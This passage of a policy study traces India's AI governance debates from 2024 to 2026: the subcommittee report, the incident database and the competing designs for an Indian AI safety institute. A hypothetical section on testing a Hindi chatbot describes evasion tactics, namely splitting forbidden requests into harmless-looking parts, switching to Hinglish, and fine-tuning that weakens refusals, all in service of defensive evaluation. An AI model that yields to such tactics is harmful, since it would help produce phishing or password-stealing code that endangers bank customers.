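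At an AI summit in Delhi in February, Vaishnaw said the new phase would have "a huge focus on research and development", innovation, wider use of AI and more shared computing power, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon*. The list did not include safety. Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) reports that the government would also add 20,000 GPUs to the 38,000 it already had. The existing total was already nearly four times the Mission's original target.

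By September 2026 there was also talk of a Rs 20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund, almost twice the size of the original Mission. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that KBS Sidhu had asked the central government to give Punjab a fair share of the fund for farming, water management and Punjabi-language AI models.

The Cabinet appears not to have decided on a second phase by early December 2026, and the first has continued past the end date Vaishnaw gave. On 2 December the Mission was inviting proposals for AI in cancer care, with pilot grants of up to Rs 50 lakh per team, according to webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions* (2026). The delay gives MeitY time to include a proper budget for the institute in the next phase.

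## The expert report on AI governance written during 2024

While MeitY was issuing and withdrawing advisories, an expert subcommittee was writing a report for the government on AI governance. Its six recommendations included a coordinating committee, a technical office inside MeitY and a database of AI failures, but not a safety institute. The technical office would, however, have done part of such an institute's work.

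The subcommittee belonged to the PSA-chaired Advisory Group, which brought several ministries together to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The group probably began in September 2023, the date given in slides by the subcommittee's chair. Independent Directors Databank (2025) also places the group's formation before the subcommittee's. USISPF (2025), a business group that promotes trade between the US and India, instead dates the Advisory Group to 9 November 2023, the day MeitY formed the subcommittee.

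Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, chaired the subcommittee. CeRAI's newsletter had criticised both March advisories and called for several agencies to oversee AI together, which is close to what the subcommittee recommended.

The report's main idea, an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation, was circulating early in 2024. In March, Mishra reported in *Govt panel for an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation* that a committee from several ministries had asked for such a body in February. The committee also wanted companies to disclose cases in which their AI harmed a user. Mishra's sources did not name the committee, so it may not have been the one that wrote Ravindran's report. The Hindustan Times had the contents of Ravindran's report by October, and MeitY published it on 6 January 2025.

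MeitY at first gave the public three weeks to comment, less time than NITI Aayog had originally allowed in 2020. It later extended the deadline to 27 February, according to IndiaAI, and received more than 2,500 submissions. The minister announced the safety institute in January, before the consultation closed.

### Principles, stages and actors

The subcommittee considered the principles of NITI Aayog and NASSCOM a good baseline. It also drew heavily on the OECD's, as Mondaq notes. It arrived at eight:

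1. Transparency, including telling people when they are dealing with AI
2. Accountability of developers and deployers for what their systems do
3. Safety, reliability and robustness
4. Privacy and security
5. Fairness and non-discrimination
6. Human-centred values and "do no harm"
7. Inclusive and sustainable innovation
8. Digital-by-design governance, which means using technology to govern technology

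Storyboard18 quotes a passage from the report that refers to "seven principles", not eight. The passage may leave out the eighth because it is about the government's methods rather than AI systems.

To apply the principles, the subcommittee divided the life of an AI system into three stages. Development covers design, training and testing. Deployment means putting the system into use. Diffusion is the long-term stage, when many systems are in use across many sectors. At each stage, the subcommittee wanted the government to consider everyone involved: the people the data describes ("data principals"), data providers, developers, deployers and end-users.

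Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses tumours in older women. The data provider may have supplied too few scans of older women, the developer may not have tested the software on them, or the hospital may be using it on patients it was never meant for. A rule that applied only to developers would address just one of these three causes.

Diffusion is the most original part of the scheme. If one bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person can go to another bank, but if every bank buys the same software, the person cannot borrow anywhere. No bank has done anything worse than before, so a regulator that examined the banks one at a time would probably not notice the problem.

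The subcommittee doubted that "command-and-control" regulation could keep up with so many participants. It therefore proposed a "techno-legal" approach, in which technical systems supplement the law. Its example was the consent artefact, a digital record of a person's permission to share data, which MeitY had already proposed for other purposes. A similar record could give everyone in the chain a permanent identity and log what they did. Together with the participants' contracts, this record would help show who was liable, and each company would have a reason to demand good behaviour from its suppliers.

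Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025), in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, objected that consent artefacts had not been designed to identify every participant in a chain. They are right that the report drew a broad conclusion from one example. A court could use a log to establish who supplied the hospital's software, but someone would still have to test the software to find out why it missed the tumours. A foreign developer who gives a model away may also have no contract with the hospital and little reason to join the scheme.

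### When to regulate, and what the law already covers

The subcommittee argued that regulation burdens everyone, so the risk of harm "has to be real and specific" before regulation is worth discussing. It also counted lost innovation as a harm, because unclear law can stop people from building things.

This is a reasonable test for most software. It works badly for rare, severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the first specific evidence may be a disaster. Deliberate testing could produce evidence earlier, but it requires an organisation able to do the tests.

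For regulated industries such as banking and health, the subcommittee wanted the government to try existing law first, including the rules on liability. But it accepted that risks could spread from one sector to another and that high risks might arise outside the regulated sectors. It therefore suggested examining a baseline framework for transparency and responsibility that would apply to all AI. It also thought that classifying systems purely by computing power or data might not work, since risk depends on context as well as capability. Including capability was an advance on the work of NITI Aayog and TRAI, which had both concentrated on how people use AI.

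The subcommittee also commented on whether an AI company is an intermediary, a question that had divided lawyers in March 2024. It noted that providers and deployers of AI cannot claim safe harbour by default because they often "select or modify the content", which an intermediary must not do if it wants immunity. SFIT Library points out that this was an observation, not a recommendation. The observation still undermines the March advisories, which had treated AI developers as intermediaries.

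Copyright was one area where the subcommittee found a real problem in existing law. Suppose, for example, that an Indian start-up wants to train a Hindi language model on newspaper archives.

1. The start-up copies the articles onto its own computers. Indian law gives copyright holders the exclusive right to store and copy their work, so the start-up may have infringed copyright before the model has produced a single word.
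2. It looks for an exception. The Copyright Act of 1957 has a closed list of them, and the most relevant, section 52(1)(a)(i), covers private or personal use, including research. The subcommittee called its scope "extremely narrow", and a company building a commercial product would struggle to fit within it.
3. It therefore needs permission from each copyright holder. That is feasible for three newspapers but hardly for millions of web pages.

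The subcommittee then asked, but did not answer, whether the law should let developers train on large datasets without everyone's approval and, if so, under what conditions. The Secretariat, a news site, complained in *MeitY's AI Regulation Report* that the whole document raised such questions without answering them clearly.

Dadhich and colleagues wanted the government to choose between following the European Union, which lets developers mine publicly available text unless the owner opts out, and setting up a licensing system in which developers pay reasonable fees. They warned that Indian developers were at a disadvantage in the meantime, and that more lawsuits would follow the one between the news agency ANI and OpenAI.

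They also noted that the data protection Act lets companies process publicly available data freely. This is slightly too broad, because the exemption covers only personal data that people have published themselves or that someone had a legal duty to publish. Even so, a start-up could be free to use someone's blog post under privacy law and still infringe that person's copyright.

An opt-out would also raise a technical problem if an author objects after the start-up has trained its model. The machine unlearning project at IIT Jodhpur could help solve this.

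### The committee and the secretariat

The subcommittee made six recommendations:

1. Create a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or Governance Group.
2. Set up a Technical Secretariat in MeitY to support it.
3. Build a database of AI incidents.
4. Persuade industry to make voluntary commitments.
5. Examine technical measures against AI risks.
6. Form a sub-group to advise MeitY on proposed legislation such as the Digital India Act.

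The first two would have created new bodies, and the secretariat would have carried out the next three.

| | Coordination committee | Technical Secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Possibly the PSA | Housed and administered by MeitY |
| Official members or staff | MeitY, NITI Aayog, TEC, the Bureau of Indian Standards, other departments, and sector bodies including the RBI, SEBI, TRAI, the insurance regulator and the ICMR | MeitY officials, and officers on loan from other departments and regulators |
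| Outsiders | People able to speak for developers, deployers, data providers, data principals and end-users | Experts from universities and industry, young professionals and consultants |
| Main work | Joint guidance, stronger laws, self-regulation, Indian datasets | Studying the AI industry and its risks, advising the committee |
| Legal standing | An "empowered mechanism" that would work through its members' existing powers | Advisory, with no power to enforce |

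The subcommittee wanted the committee because each authority had only a partial view. It was particularly concerned about private companies that did not deal with any regulator, and wanted the committee to make their systems visible and assess the risks without stifling innovation through heavy regulation. TRAI had wanted a new statutory authority to fill this gap.

The committee would have been a better forum than TRAI's proposed advisory body, which reserved no seat for the RBI or for users. But like NITI Aayog's Council for Ethics and Technology, it could not have made its guidance binding unless a member with enforcement powers, such as the RBI, enforced it. The committee would have been weak even in health, because the ICMR, which the subcommittee listed as a sector regulator, can only advise.

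The Internet Governance Project (2025) supported the committee in principle. Dadhich and colleagues did too, but asked that it include civil society members and representatives of the states that had made the most progress with AI. They also worried that the government might use a central committee as a reason to stop studying AI sector by sector.

The secretariat was more controversial. The subcommittee wanted it to give the government a "systems-level understanding" of AI in India, and left another sub-group to propose its structure and terms of reference. Board Stewardship's *MeitY To House AI Technical Secretariat As Part Of New Governance Plan* adds that the secretariat would develop standards for data security, environmental impact and the labelling of AI-generated media. The summary, based on an Economic Times report, describes the secretariat as replacing earlier proposals for a statutory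 regulator.

Dadhich and colleagues feared "regulatory capture", where the secretariat would serve the government or large companies instead of the public. They expected it to treat the government's own AI projects more gently than private ones, especially since the data protection Act already gives the state wide exemptions. They proposed that the secretariat be overseen by an independent board with members from universities, industry, civil society and the legislature.

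Their worry was justified, although a body without enforcement powers could do little to suppress private competitors. The greater danger was that it would keep quiet about public systems. An officer on loan from a ministry and expecting to return has good reason not to write a critical paper about that ministry's software. An independent board could have helped by deciding what the secretariat published. Instead, the government later put the IT minister, not the PSA, in charge of the committee's successor, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

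*India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Sridhar, 2025) mentioned the safety institute as a separate plan that MeitY was considering at the same time. Like an institute, the secretariat would have assessed risks, gathered information and advised the government without regulating anyone. But it would have had no laboratory, and while its staff could have read a company's safety report on a model, the subcommittee did not ask them to test the model themselves. With both bodies in MeitY, the obvious arrangement would have been for the institute to run the tests and the secretariat to take the results to the regulators.

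### The incident database

The subcommittee wanted the database because nobody knew how often AI caused harm in India. It defined an incident broadly, to include cyberattacks, malfunctions, discrimination, privacy violations, threats to physical safety and "unexpected emergent behaviour".

Public bodies that used AI, including those working with private partners, would be the first to report to the database. Private companies could report voluntarily. Reports would be confidential and meant to reduce harm rather than find fault, since organisations that expect punishment tend to hide their mistakes. The subcommittee suggested that CERT-In might run the database under the secretariat's guidance.

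A database like this could be very useful within government. If one state's welfare software wrongly cancelled pensions, the secretariat could warn every other state that had bought the same software. Air accident investigations, which NITI Aayog admired in 2018, prevent further crashes in the same way.

A private company's reasons for taking part are less clear. A report could embarrass the company or help someone sue it, and the benefits would mostly go to others. CERT-In was also an awkward choice for a confidential, blame-free system, because it can compel companies to hand over information. A company might reasonably wonder whether its voluntary report would lead to a compulsory inquiry.

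The subcommittee wanted evidence of real and specific harm before regulating, but it let the companies that might be regulated decide whether to supply it. If few of them reported, the database would make private AI look safer than it was.

Most suggestions from the consultation were practical. Dadhich and colleagues asked for clearer categories, perhaps with colour codes for urgency, and for a procedure that would spare companies from reporting the same failure to several agencies. The Internet Governance Project noted that incident databases already existed elsewhere. India could have started from their format, although they are unlikely to contain many reports about Indian public services such as pension offices.

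### Voluntary commitments and technical measures

The secretariat would also have asked the whole industry to commit to transparency, and the makers of highly capable or widely deployed systems to make some "baseline commitments". These could include regular transparency reports, internal and external red-teaming, and review by qualified third parties, and the details could vary by sector. The subcommittee preferred voluntary commitments because companies could choose measures that were meaningful and practical for them, while regulators could at least see what the companies were doing.

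The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025) replied that self-regulation and broad principles were a helpful start but "simply not enough" to protect people's rights. It asked for enforceable legal standards based on constitutional values and was concerned about mass data scraping, automated profiling and algorithmic bias in gig work. A delivery rider whose app cuts their pay gains little from the company's transparency report unless they can also challenge the decision.

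Dadhich and colleagues thought that companies might find the commitments hard to keep because even developers do not fully understand how their AI models work. This concern is less convincing, because a red team can find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions by asking it in many different ways, without knowing how it arrives at its answers.

The larger difficulty was finding the reviewers. The subcommittee did not say who would count as a qualified third party, and a company that chooses and pays its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. A safety institute could have reviewed the most capable models itself, or published review methods for others to use.

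The subcommittee was cautious about technical measures and asked the secretariat only to examine whether they were suitable. The main examples concerned deepfakes. Rishikaa and Singh (2025) explain in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* that existing law already applied to malicious deepfakes, so the difficulty was in enforcing it. Watermarks and labels might help people recognise a fake, and fact-checking might limit its effect.

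The subcommittee had been at work for a year when judges hearing two petitions about deepfakes set a faster timetable for a separate committee. On 21 November 2024, they gave the government a week to appoint the committee's members, according to CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*. They wanted it to consult victims as well as platforms and to report within three months if possible.

The last recommendation, for a sub-group on the Digital India Act, was about digital industries in general. The sub-group would have suggested ways to strengthen the law, the regulators' technical capacity and the system for handling complaints. This was the only one of the six recommendations directly about legislation, and it depended on a bill the government had not introduced.

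### Definitions, risk levels and Indian conditions

The subcommittee chose not to define AI. The Centre for Internet & Society welcomed the report but asked for a clear scope. The Internet Governance Project suggested replacing the term "AI" with "advanced machine learning", a technology used for about thirty years in products such as spam filters. A definition mattered little for the principles, but the incident database needed one. Without it, one agency might report every email that a spam filter misfiled while another reported only injuries.

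Dadhich and colleagues wanted two further distinctions. The first was between AI that businesses sell to each other, where contracts could settle most disputes, and AI that consumers use, where users need stronger protection. These categories easily overlap in practice. For example, a bank may buy its lending software from another business, but the person refused a loan is a consumer.

The second was a set of risk levels like those in the EU AI Act. They argued that without such levels, a chatbot might face the same rules as biometric surveillance. The subcommittee was proposing hardly any binding rules, so the burden on chatbots would have been small. The more realistic danger was that surveillance would be regulated too lightly.

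Their broadest criticism was that the subcommittee had relied on principles from rich countries, whose priorities differ from India's. Where doctors or officials are scarce, an imperfect AI system may be better than no service, so India might sensibly accept risks that Switzerland would not. They wanted India to develop principles for the Global South, but did not suggest what these should be.

The subcommittee had more usefully proposed that the committee encourage people to create Indian datasets for measuring fairness and bias. India can use the same principle of fairness as other countries and still need different tests. A test written in the United States will probably check whether a hiring system treats black and white applicants equally, but it is unlikely to check whether the system marks down applicants whose surnames Indian employers associate with a lower caste.

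## The 2024 proposals for an Indian AI safety institute

Between June and December 2024, researchers, lawyers and campaigners proposed several designs for an Indian AI safety institute. Hardly any wanted it to be a regulator. They disagreed about where it should sit, who should run it, and whether it should test AI models itself or tell companies how to test them. MeitY consulted on the institute's design in October, but had not publicly settled these questions by the end of the year.

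### Supporters and doubters

Mohanty and Bharadwaj opened the debate on 28 June with a short essay for Carnegie India. They thought an institute would keep India's place in international talks and give expert backing to the safety tools that the IndiaAI Mission was about to fund. It could also help Indian companies sell abroad if other countries recognised its tests. A company in Pune that sold medical software to a Japanese hospital, for example, might not have to test it twice. Mohanty and Bharadwaj asked only that the government start a "strategic dialogue" about the need for an institute, and did not choose between the foreign designs.

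The benefit to exporters depends on Indian tests resembling foreign ones, but most later writers wanted tests designed for India. Institutes can meet both aims by sharing a method and supplying their own content. For example, two institutes can score a chatbot's answers the same way even if one asks questions in Japanese and the other in Tamil.

*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) reported that by September those discussing the idea in government, industry and civil society were divided. Supporters thought an Indian institute could encourage other developing countries to set up their own, so that rich countries would not write the global norms alone. They also thought it could supply technical skills the government might lack. Doubters in industry and policymaking asked whether it would become another bureaucracy, what it would add when so many ministries already had views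 on AI, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to.

Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, thought much of this scepticism came from seeing the existing institutes as rule-making bodies. That was a misunderstanding, since only the European AI Office enforces rules.

Chaudhuri's own proposal differed most from the foreign institutes. The body would be based at a leading technology university, or at an incubation hub for social projects that brought companies and academics together. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there alongside Germans and Americans on farming, water and health. They would have cheap computing power and adapt open-source language models using data from India and similar countries. Ministries would continue to handle all regulation. Chaudhuri added that the body did not need to be called an institute.

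Chaudhuri's proposal would create a good laboratory but hardly a safety institute. Building a model that advises farmers on irrigation requires different people from testing whether a chatbot helps hackers, and Chaudhuri assigned nobody to the testing. The more useful part of the proposal was placing the institute at a university, which can hire researchers whom a ministry would struggle to attract. A university also has no power to regulate anyone, which answers the doubters' first worry.

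### The October consultation

MeitY held its consultation meeting on 7 October 2024 and sent participants its questions beforehand. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), a letter of 4 October, reproduces them. In slightly shortened form, they were:

1. What should the institute's core objectives be, and which organisational structure would best support them?
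2. How can it develop Indian safety tools that suit the country's "unique challenges"?
3. Who should its strategic partners be?
4. How can it persuade important stakeholders to support AI safety?
5. How can it build and maintain national and international partnerships?
6. What role should it play in global discussions and standards?

Four of the six are about partners, support or diplomacy. None is about money, legal powers or the institute's access to AI models, the things that most limit what a safety institute can do. Money did come up at the meeting, according to Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*.

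Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who ran the IndiaAI Mission, chaired the meeting. Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, which relays a Hindustan Times report based on six people who knew about the discussions, lists some of those who received the questions:

- the companies Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI
- the industry bodies NASSCOM, Broadband India Forum and BSA
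- several IITs
- two policy consultancies, The Quantum Hub and The Dialogue
- two civil society groups, the Digital Empowerment Foundation and Access Now

*BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute* (Sanzgiri, 2024) lists the same names. All five companies are American, although NASSCOM could represent Indian ones. Neither list includes a sector regulator, TEC or the Bureau of Indian Standards, although the institute would have to fit its work around theirs. As public bodies, they may have been consulted separately.

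Officials told the participants that the institute would help set standards, frameworks and guidelines but would not regulate. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), an account of a later discussion, adds that the ministry stressed building in safety at the design stage, working with foreign institutes, and consolidating the existing work of Indian bodies.

### The Digital Empowerment Foundation's plan

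The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi charity that helps poor communities use digital tools, made the most unusual proposals. It wanted the institute to concentrate on data quality and ethics, because it thought organisations such as CERT-In already covered governance, risk management and public education. It was less worried about the security of AI systems than about bad decisions by systems trained on unsuitable or limited data. It also wanted the institute to look at how companies produce AI, including how they collect data and use water and energy, and to find ways for users to complain.

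The institute would be an intergovernmental organisation involving central and state governments, with a board of experts. Civil society groups that had raised AI safety issues in India would have at least 20% of the representation. The ministries of labour, IT, health and education, among others, would share the leadership. This body would have been much broader than the one MeitY was planning, and each ministry could explain how AI affects its field. It would also have been slower, because the ministries would have to agree on a work programme and each would have its own AI projects to protect.

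The charity's boldest proposal was a separate safety committee for every AI innovation. Each committee would identify what could go wrong in India and would have to approve the product before anyone deployed it. It would include an outside member with a proven record in ethical AI, chosen with the help of a database of suitable people kept by the institute. The charity modelled these committees on the internal ones that Indian employers set up to hear sexual harassment complaints, which also have an outside member.

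The committee proposed by the Digital Empowerment Foundation would know a product better than a distant official would, and its outside member could ask questions that the product team had avoided. But the foundation did not specify who would appoint the committee or what would happen if the outside member disagreed with everyone else. Applying the requirement to "every innovation" would also cover thousands of small products, such as spam filters and photo editors, and India did not have thousands of qualified outsiders. A requirement limited to the most capable models and a few high-risk uses would have been more practical.

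The proposal also conflicted with what officials announced three days later. If a product needs clearance before release, someone has to punish companies that skip it. The government had dropped its own demand for permission in March and was unlikely to accept a broader one in October.

### Hubs, spokes and separation from rule-making

*India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024), an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, proposed a hub-and-spoke structure. Sahiba worked at The Dialogue, one of the organisations MeitY had consulted. The hub would sit under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar and set the agenda. The spokes would represent start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society and government bodies. Together they would test systems, help write standards and advise policymakers and companies.

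Sahiba wanted the institute to focus on the safety of AI applications in individual sectors, such as health care, finance and logistics. This suits a country that mostly uses AI models rather than building the most advanced ones, and a flaw in a hospital's software may depend on how Indian hospitals work. However, like NITI Aayog's and TRAI's plans, it might leave nobody to examine a foreign model used in several sectors.

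Ikigai Law, a firm that advises technology companies, held a roundtable with more than twenty people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. They agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers. Several favoured a central hub linked to regional centres and sector experts, while others preferred a consortium of universities, companies and government bodies that would pool their staff and money.

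Roundtable participants mostly saw the institute as a source of guidance on designing tests, and less as a laboratory for running them. It would write voluntary standards, build evaluation tools for India's many languages, and offer sandboxes. Participants also wanted evaluation to continue after a model's release. One compared this to assessing a new employee, whose work is reviewed over time and not only at the interview. The comparison fits because companies update their models and users find new purposes for them. But continuous evaluation requires far more resources than a single test, and participants listed computing power, data and skilled staff among the main shortages.

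On 2 December, The Hindu published the clearest argument for keeping the institute separate from regulators. Gokulam Seek IAS's *What India’s AI Safety Institute could do*, a summary for civil service exam candidates, describes a body under the IndiaAI Mission that would do research, assess risks and work on standards, independently of anyone who makes or enforces rules. The institute would focus on harms that rich countries might overlook, including social exclusion, risks to women and effects on the labour market, and would raise them with the network of foreign institutes.

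The argument for separation was that companies share information more freely with a body that cannot punish them. This is plausible, but the supporting evidence was weaker. The article claimed that strict controls had discouraged innovation and sharing in the European Union and China. But by December 2024 the EU AI Act had been in force for only four months and most of its duties did not yet apply, so nobody could have known what it had discouraged.

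Sridhar was nearly alone in this debate in wanting an institute with legal powers. Most of the other participants wanted the institute to exist and knew that the ministry did not want another regulator, so they had little reason to ask for powers that might have caused the proposal to fail.

### The question in Parliament

In a parliamentary question to MeitY on 20 December 2024, Derek O'Brien asked whether the government saw the institute as "an advisor and not a regulator" and whether there was a procedure for selecting its members.

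MeitY's reply in the Rajya Sabha answered neither part of the question. The ministry began with the slogan "AI for All", then reported that Stanford University ranked India among the top four countries for AI and that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, ranked it first for its share of projects. An annex lists 27 towns and cities that were to get data laboratories, including Gorakhpur and Leh.

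Only the last paragraph was about the institute. MeitY said it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies about the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model". It said the institute was meant to be "a key pillar in advancing AI governance", which could describe either an adviser or a regulator.

The silence is odd because officials had already told companies in October that the institute would not regulate. They may have been reluctant to commit the minister in Parliament before the design was final, but members of Parliament were told less than Google had been. The unanswered question about selection also mattered, because an advisory body's influence depends heavily on who its members are. The Digital Empowerment Foundation had proposed a quota for civil society, but there was still no public selection procedure that could have included one.

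### What other bodies already did

Skeptics had asked what an institute would add. For each of its five main functions, at least one public body was already doing related work.

| Function | Who did related work in 2024 | What was left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | STQC for ordinary software; universities and TEC, which were building fairness and audit tools | Testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities |
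| Standards | The Bureau of Indian Standards and TEC | Common tests for chatbots in Indian languages |
| Incident reporting | CERT-In, for cybersecurity | Collecting reports of bias, dangerous advice and other failures that are not cyberattacks |
| Advice to regulators | NITI Aayog and the PSA's Advisory Group | Giving regulators test results for particular models |
| Foreign cooperation | MeitY, at summits and in international organisations | Joint testing with foreign institutes |

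More organisations worked on standards than in any other field. The Bureau of Indian Standards' AI committee, LITD 30, included STQC, Tata Consultancy Services and the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One of the Bureau's attendance lists covers three meetings, and STQC attended all of them. In another list, the Department of Science and Technology missed all three meetings, while IIT Madras, whose alternate member was Balaraman Ravindran, attended one. The institute could have joined this committee instead of starting its own. Such committees work by consensus and take a long time, so it would be sensible for the institute to write and try out new tests quickly, and for the Bureau to turn the ones that worked into standards.

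Incident reporting had a bigger gap. CERT-In was the obvious body to tell if a chatbot's operator lost its users' passwords, but no agency had the job of collecting reports that a chatbot had given hundreds of people the wrong dose of a medicine. The expert subcommittee wanted a database for such cases. New Kerala reports that a later government white paper still described one as a plan, now open to reports from companies, researchers and civil society as well as public bodies. An institute would need these reports to decide what to test. For example, three reports of wrong doses in Marathi would be a good reason to test medical answers in that language.

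Regulators had many advisers on principles, but nobody to tell them how a particular model behaved. The subcommittee's proposed Technical Secretariat would not have tested models either. In a 2025 paper on self-regulation in AI, Mohanty suggested that the institute write benchmarks and guide industry, while a separate Technical Advisory Council helped government agencies assess risks. Separating the two might keep advice to the state independent of companies. But both bodies would need to hire from the same small group of experts, and the council would often need the institute's test results before giving advice.

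India took an active part in international work on AI but had no laboratory to contribute. It had chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an alliance of 29 countries, from November 2022. The Global IndiaAI Summit in 2024 included a session on safety, trust and governance, according to GPAI (2024). MeitY also held a consultation on AI ethics with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at which Singh and the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, spoke (SME Street's *UNESCO, MeitY Host AI Ethics Consultation in New Delhi*). Diplomats and senior officials can agree on principles at such events, but they have no test results to compare with those of British scientists who have spent a month trying to break a model.

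### Testing a Hindi chatbot

Suppose that in November 2024 a start-up in Lucknow has built a general-purpose Hindi chatbot. It took a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and trained it further on Hindi text. Before launch, the founders want to know whether the chatbot is biased and whether it would help criminals carry out cyberattacks.

No law requires them to find out. The second March advisory requires them to label the chatbot if it is under-tested or unreliable, but they decide for themselves whether it is.

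To test for bias, they could write 500 pairs of requests that differ only in a surname. Each pair might ask for a reference for a job applicant, once with a surname that Indians associate with a high caste and once with a surname associated with a low caste. Hindi speakers would then score the references without seeing the names. If one group's references consistently score higher, the chatbot is biased.

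Gender is harder to test, and a translated English test would probably miss part of it. The verb in the Hindi for "I work in a bank" usually shows whether a man or a woman is writing, unlike in English, so the chatbot can often infer users' gender from ordinary sentences about themselves. A good test would send each question in both masculine and feminine forms and check whether women get different advice about, say, careers or loans. TEC's fairness standard could help the founders compare groups, but counting refused loans is much easier than scoring paragraphs of advice. The project to build tools for the standard was also still under way.

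The founders would find even less help with cyber misuse. STQC could check whether the start-up's own software was secure, and CERT-In could help if someone attacked it, but neither body's job includes testing whether the chatbot would help someone attack others. The founders would have to hire testers to ask for things like a convincing message from a fake bank or a program that steals passwords. The testers would ask in Hindi, English, and the mixture of the two that many Indians type in Roman letters. They would also split forbidden requests into harmless-looking parts. The original developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests mainly in English, and the start-up's further training may have weakened those refusals.

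The testers would also need a baseline for the results. The chatbot adds little danger if a search engine provides the same fake bank message in ten seconds, but it adds a lot if it writes a different, believable message for each of 10,000 victims.

The proposals of 2024 would have helped this start-up in very different ways:

- Under the Digital Empowerment Foundation's plan, the founders would set up a safety committee, find an outside member in the institute's database, and wait for clearance.
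- Chaudhuri's university hub could offer cheap computing power and knowledgeable colleagues, but no official test.
- Sahiba's institute would offer testing and advice organised by sector. A general chatbot belongs to no sector, because the same user may ask about crops, a fever and a loan within five minutes.
- The institute that the Ikigai Law roundtable described would publish guidance and perhaps provide a sandbox, and the founders would run the tests themselves.
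- The institute described in The Hindu would assess risks and work on standards, so it could study the chatbot if the founders agreed.

The institute could publish the bias test, let the start-up run it, and check a sample of the results. Publishing the test would let developers train their models to pass it, but the institute could keep part of it private. The institute should run the cyber test itself and keep the questions secret, because criminals could also use a public list of requests that get past chatbots' safeguards.

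If 40 of 1,000 attempts produced a usable fake bank message, the institute could report a rate of 4% and compare it with the rates for other chatbots. Neither test would determine whether the chatbot was ready.

Suitable tests would still have been hard to get two years after the 2024 proposals. In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed out the lack of Indian benchmarks for AI, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

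### Would it be another layer of bureaucracy?

Chaudhuri reported that companies mainly feared having to deal with one more government body. An institute without powers could not fine them or delay a launch, and they could ignore its letters. But MeitY did not ease their fear when it refused to confirm in Parliament that the institute would have no powers, and a voluntary test can become compulsory later if a regulator adopts it.

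The government held that sector regulators would deal with harm from AI. In October 2025 Singh said the ICMR would be the main regulator of AI in health care and the RBI of AI in finance, according to The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025). Neither body is responsible for general chatbots, so there was room for an institute that did not duplicate an existing regulator's work.

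The institute's design still risked duplication. A hub with a dozen spokes needs meetings, contracts and progress reports before it tests anything, and if a spoke misses a serious flaw, the hub may blame the spoke, which may in turn blame its instructions. A single laboratory with twenty staff would have been easier to run and to hold responsible.

### Was it a Western agenda?

The suspicion had some basis. Britain and the United States had started the movement, and both were mainly interested in the risks of the most advanced models. People who negotiated the GPAI declaration of December 2023 told Chaudhuri that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety. This was a reasonable priority for a country with few advanced chips of its own.

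Supporters replied that staying out would leave the agenda to others. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (October 2026) likewise argued that if India waited, other countries would define AI safety for the developing world. Participants in Ikigai Law's roundtable also warned against copying Western methods without adapting them. By then, the idea had spread beyond the West. Singapore and Japan had institutes, and Chaudhuri cited reports that China was seriously considering one.

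The reply is convincing for risks such as caste bias, for which India does have to write its own tests. It is hardly needed for a program that steals passwords, which works the same way in India as in Britain and could harm Indian bank customers as much as British ones. India could use foreign cyber tests with few changes and spend its limited money on the tests that nobody else would write.

### Did the government have the expertise?

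The March advisories had already led critics to question whether the government could assess new AI systems at all, according to StudyIQ, another exam-coaching company. Supporters of an institute saw the same lack of capacity as a reason to build one. Both sides were right, because the government could not judge models in 2024 and would not learn to without employing people to do it.

Funding was the harder problem. Britain started its institute with £100 million, or about Rs 1,100 crore according to Odisha Bytes, more than fifty times what the IndiaAI Mission had set aside for all its safety work over five years. Sahiba wanted the Indian institute to be well funded and staffed with leading researchers, and praised the British one for working like a start-up inside government, but did not estimate the cost.

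Universities were the cheapest option because they already employed researchers and had students who could help. This is probably why so many of the proposals included them, and the government's January 2025 design also used a hub and spokes. But professors are rewarded for publishing new methods, not for running the same test on every new model, and some take research money from the companies whose models they would examine. Universities also cannot easily handle secret information about weapons. A small permanent staff in the hub could do the routine and secret work and leave universities to develop new methods.

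### Could it get access to the models?

An institute without legal powers cannot make a company hand over a model. This was the most serious of the four objections, and most of the 2024 proposals did not deal with it.

Much testing needs no permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, or question a released chatbot through its public website within the company's terms of use. An Indian institute could have started this way in 2024, and its results on Hindi or Bengali would have been useful straight away.

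But it could not have tested a closed model before its release, when mistakes are easiest to fix, or examined a version without safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to help a hacker may comply once someone finds the right wording, so testers need to know what the model could do without its safeguards.

The American and British institutes got early access by signing agreements with AI companies, as Gokulam Seek IAS notes, and the article in The Hindu presented them as an example for India. Companies had reasons to sign, since governments hold secret knowledge about weapons and cooperation might help companies avoid stricter rules. India could offer a very large market and tests in languages that the companies' staff did not speak. It had less to offer on the most dangerous capabilities, because it had no team experienced in testing for them.

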